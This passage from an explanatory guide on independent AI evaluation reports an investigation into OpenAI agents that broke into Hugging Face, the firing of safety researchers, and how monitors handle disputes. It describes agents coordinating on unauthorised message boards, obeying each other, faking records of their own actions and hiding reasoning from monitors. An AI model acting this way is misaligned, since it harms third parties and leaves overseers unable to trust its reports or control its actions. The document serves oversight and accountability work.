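2. **Compare the question with known worries.** Leaked documents, lawsuits and complaints from former staff often show what a company fears. If the assessment avoids all of it, someone probably steered it. The outsider can't tell who did, or whether the monitor asked for more and the company refused.

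3. **Count the bad findings.** On the figures above, a free monitor would have about a 6% chance of completing ten independent assessments without one ($0.76^{10}$). A monitor that suppressed half would have about a 28% chance. Ten clean reports in a row should therefore raise suspicion, but they could also mean that the companies were safer than the 30% assumed here, or that the tests were weak.

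4. **Compare the monitor's treatment of partners and strangers.** Milder language for the same fault is a bad sign, especially if the monitor softened it after a partnership began. As with Common Sense's ratings, a difference in verdicts may only reflect a difference in products.

5. **Look for a second opinion.** If a monitor without ties to the company tests the same version and finds much more, the first monitor has something to explain. The disagreement doesn't show which of them is wrong. Agreement is weak evidence if both relied on the same company data.

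6. **Check what the monitor disclosed.** Several evaluators follow AEF-1, a voluntary standard that asks about testing conditions and conflicts of interest. Under it, SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to five business days for testing its Astra model, that it got four, and that the standard considers at least 20 often necessary. SecureBio also said it had narrowed its assessment. Disclosures like this tell readers how much to discount a result, but not whether a friendship or a hope of future work changed anyone's judgement.

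7. **Ask for the log of changes.** Conclusions that softened after the company commented, without new evidence, suggest that the monitor gave way. The log can't reveal a criticism that the monitor decided not to write down in the first place.

8. **Check the company's data against another source.** Bagchi and colleagues found the drop in untrustworthy news this way, four years after the experiment. The method can expose a misleading result even if everyone on the project acted honestly, but it can't establish anyone's motive. It also depends on data from outside the project, and theirs came from Meta too. By the time they published, Meta hadn't updated that data set since 2022.

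## Handling disputes, dismissals and withdrawal

A monitor that notices a gap in the company's data has to decide how hard to press for the rest. METR and Redwood Research faced that decision in August 2026, while investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. They got most of the missing data by measuring the gap and describing it in their drafts. Five weeks after they published, OpenAI dismissed their main technical contact and two of his colleagues.

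### The Hugging Face investigation

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigators' terms in unusual detail. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, both METR employees, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked on contract to METR. OpenAI paid them nothing but gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000 over the six days.

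An agreement of 29 July allowed the investigators to examine events from 26 June to 13 July and answer seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such cases. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their misbehaviour. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. It also excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, although OpenAI said in August that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May.

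On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. It added about 200 more when the investigators asked for broader data, and late on the last day it handed over a full copy of the message board the agents had used to coordinate. In the draft of 1 August, the investigators therefore wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions. They then proposed a wider set of data, but told OpenAI they would go ahead without it if the report could state the limits clearly. OpenAI chose to go ahead without the wider set because it would take a long time to assemble, and invited the investigators back to ask about the data they already had.

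On the second visit, the investigators tested how complete the transcripts were. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and found 15 about the attack, but could trace only three of those to an agent whose transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, including some the investigators had already seen. The investigators took a new sample of 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them. The fuller set also showed that agents had faked entries in the records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts.

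The test probably achieved more than a general complaint would have. A company can easily dismiss "we may be missing something", but its own staff can check "we found three of 15", as OpenAI's did. The investigators were also fortunate, because nothing in the agreement they describe required OpenAI to invite them back.

The investigators still had no access to the main model, which was reportedly off limits even to OpenAI's own researchers. They had far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse it. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators didn't notice it lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have.

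#### The editing

OpenAI could redact any non-public information, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators sent OpenAI six versions of the report in August, and it replied with comments or redactions four times. It removed some numerical details and some context about how it had trained and used the main model. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. The private report had more than 100, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others.

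The investigators also edited the report in response to OpenAI's other comments and worried about deterring companies from inviting outsiders in. Both could have softened the report, but the investigators stood by their conclusions. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to those conclusions, except where the text says so.

Readers can learn about missing evidence from that statement, but not about softened wording. The investigators could have addressed both problems by publishing the 19 August draft alongside the final version, with the same redactions in both.

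### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI's security team called in people including three safety researchers, whom it asked to unlock their personal phones. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed the three researchers in simultaneous meetings. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October.

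The table gives the researchers' accounts of what OpenAI told them, taken from KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

| Researcher | Part in the Hugging Face investigation | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Main technical contact for the outside investigators | The way he communicated with METR |
| Mikita Balesni | Worked on the investigation inside OpenAI | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations |
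| Jasmine Wang | None reported | Accessing an executive's email |

Neither side disputes that some of the three talked to Greenblatt, an outside evaluator, on the messaging app Signal, with messages set to disappear. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this was only part of the reason for the dismissals.

The main dispute is over whether anyone passed on secrets. All three researchers deny it, and Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces OpenAI's statement of 9 October, in which the company says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.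 Korbak believes it dismissed him for doing so, because he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

The timing fits both accounts. The leak concerned designs that hide a model's reasoning, and the three had been campaigning inside OpenAI against such designs. Greenblatt had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid them, and Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the subject with Greenblatt. In their published letter, the three say Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Greenblatt was both an investigator and a campaigner, so a security officer who saw the chats would have had trouble telling which role an employee was dealing with.

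OpenAI had some reason to worry about its secrets. The Free Press Journal reports that the authorities had recently arrested a man for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at the company. But OpenAI has described the violations only in general terms, and it told The Wall Street Journal that it had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself, which leaves her dismissal largely unexplained. Neither the researchers nor OpenAI can use the disappearing messages to prove whether there was a leak.

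In April 2024, OpenAI had dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. The earlier case shows OpenAI was strict about such contacts before METR's investigation, but it is weak evidence about who is right this time.

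Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. That hasn't happened so far. METR was one of the four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November, though on narrow terms. At the end of October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

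### How fear reduces what a monitor learns

The Hugging Face investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. Several mentioned that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. One pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some cases, which might explain why they obeyed each other's requests. Both subjects lay outside the agreed scope, so a nervous employee could have answered all seven questions truthfully without mentioning either.

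Employees also argue for the monitor in discussions it isn't part of. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak raised concerns that METR would get too little access. If employees stop arguing for the monitor, it gets worse terms and may never learn that better ones were possible.

Suppose four employees know of a problem that the monitor hasn't thought to ask about, and each independently has a 30% chance of mentioning it. The monitor then has about a 76% chance ($1 - 0.7^4$) of hearing about it. If fear reduces each employee's chance to 10%, the monitor's chance falls to about 34% ($1 - 0.9^4$).

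Fear also makes silence less informative. If the monitor initially put the chance of such a problem at 30%, silence from the unafraid employees would lower it to about 9%, while silence from the frightened ones would lower it only to about 22%. A monitor that doesn't know how frightened the staff are can't tell which figure to use.

The evidence that OpenAI's staff are more afraid is second-hand. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang worries that employees will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Both have a grievance against OpenAI, and there is no survey of current staff to check their accounts against.

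Still, the dismissals could frighten people even if they were justified. The remaining staff know that the person whose job was to talk to METR lost that job partly over how he did it, but they don't know what he did wrong. If OpenAI had named a specific offense, such as sending out a particular design document, employees who never do that could have relaxed. OpenAI has fair reasons to keep personnel matters private, but it could publish rules for contact with evaluators without discussing anyone's case. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the dismissed researchers asked for such rules in their letter, "so that no one has to guess".

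### What protects staff who talk to evaluators

Whistleblower law gives AI safety monitors little protection, because it mostly covers reports to governments and managers. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

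An employee can take such a report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Private evaluators such as METR aren't on the list, so an employee who tells METR about a danger doesn't get the protection they would get for telling the attorney general.

Federal trade-secret law has a similar gap. It protects people who reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected breach of the law, but not people who reveal it to a nonprofit. In the European Union, the whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The directive protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

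These laws also do little for an employee who is worried about something legal, such as building a model that hides its reasoning. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. An embedded evaluator could be that organisation if the company agreed.

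A company's permission to speak to outside assessors is more useful to staff than its promise not to retaliate against people who raise concerns, because the company still decides for itself why it dismissed someone. Anthropic's employees can check a list of subjects they can't discuss with METR before they speak, whereas an OpenAI employee can't volunteer much to Apollo without the company getting involved.

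A monitor can ask for three terms that would have helped at OpenAI:

- The company gives all staff a written list of what they may not discuss with the monitor, and permits everything else.
- Staff and the monitor use an approved channel that keeps every message. An outside law firm holds the messages and opens them only to examine a specific allegation of a leak.
- If the company disciplines anyone who dealt with the monitor, it tells the monitor within a few days, and a board committee reviews the decision.

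Monitors shouldn't use disappearing messages with a company's employees, even though that is normal in Silicon Valley, and should keep any campaigning out of conversations about an investigation. METR declined to comment on the dismissals, and may have had to, because a comment could have exposed sources or breached its agreement. But employees could more easily decide whether to talk to METR if they knew what it would do for a source who got into trouble.

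### Escalating a dispute

A monitor in a dispute should start with the steps that are least burdensome and easiest to reverse. Each step depends on a contract term that the monitor must secure before any dispute begins.

| Step | Main cost | Contract term it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Record the disagreement | A few hours, and stiffer relations with staff | The monitor can keep its notes and requests outside the company's systems |
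| Appeal to a named executive or board committee | Days of delay, and resentment from the staff it bypasses | A named person who isn't responsible for the launch must answer in writing by a deadline |
| Publish that the company withheld information | The company may share less next time | The monitor can describe refusals and redactions without approval |
| Narrow the conclusion | The report answers less | The monitor alone controls its conclusions and its list of limitations |
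| Withdraw publicly | All remaining access | The monitor can leave, give its reasons and publish what it has found |
| Go to a regulator | Legal bills, and perhaps the trust of other companies | The confidentiality clause exempts reports to authorities and testimony |

A record of the disagreement should include what the monitor asked for, who refused it, when and why. The monitor has to be able to take that record when it leaves. When the first visit to OpenAI ended, OpenAI still had the investigators' half-written draft, and it sent the draft to the investigators' own accounts the next morning. In a bitter dispute, a monitor might have to wait much longer.

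An appeal moves a dispute away from the employees who deal with the monitor every day. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which was one of the bodies the dismissed researchers wrote to. If METR had been able to bring that committee its complaints about access, Korbak wouldn't have had to make them on its behalf.

The investigators found a way to tell readers when information was missing. They tried to agree with OpenAI on how to describe each redaction. If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let them describe it in the text, they would have had to disclose in the statement at the top of the report that an important redaction existed. Such a statement is easiest to agree on at the start, when neither side knows what the investigation will find.

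Narrowing the conclusion works best in a draft, while the company can still respond. The early August drafts identified what the transcripts couldn't support, and OpenAI produced better transcripts. In a published report, the same limits are easy to ignore. When California sued OpenAI over the attack, on 16 November, the company's spokesman cited the independent report as evidence of its openness, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The report had covered only one incident and had not covered safeguards, but the suit alleges that OpenAI lacked proper safeguards and describes the attack as one of at least 80 cyber incidents.

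Public withdrawal is a much bigger step. When a financial auditor leaves an American listed company, the company has to announce it within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements, and the auditor states in a letter whether it agrees with the company's account. In October 2024 Ernst & Young resigned as auditor of Super Micro Computer, a server maker, because it could no longer rely on what management told it. The shares fell by about a third in a day. A special committee of the board later reported finding no evidence of fraud.

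AI evaluators have no such rule, but their contracts could include one. The Super Micro case also suggests that a monitor should withdraw only when it no longer believes what the company tells it or can't publish without misleading readers. If it resigns over an ordinary refusal, it may badly damage an honest company, which may then replace it with a less demanding monitor.

Regulators can demand records that a monitor can only request, though they don't always get them quickly. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena later that month. He alleges in his complaint that the company answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office, and no court has tested the allegations.

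A monitor can tell a regulator what to ask for without handing over anything secret. The Hugging Face report, for example, says that agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July and that the investigators didn't examine those events. An official who reads that knows which week's records to demand.

If people are in immediate danger, the monitor should skip the earlier steps and go to the authorities the same day. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to give developers and the public a way to report critical safety incidents. A monitor doesn't need the company's permission to file a report, but unless its contract exempts such reports from confidentiality, it may have to leave out the details that would make the report convincing.
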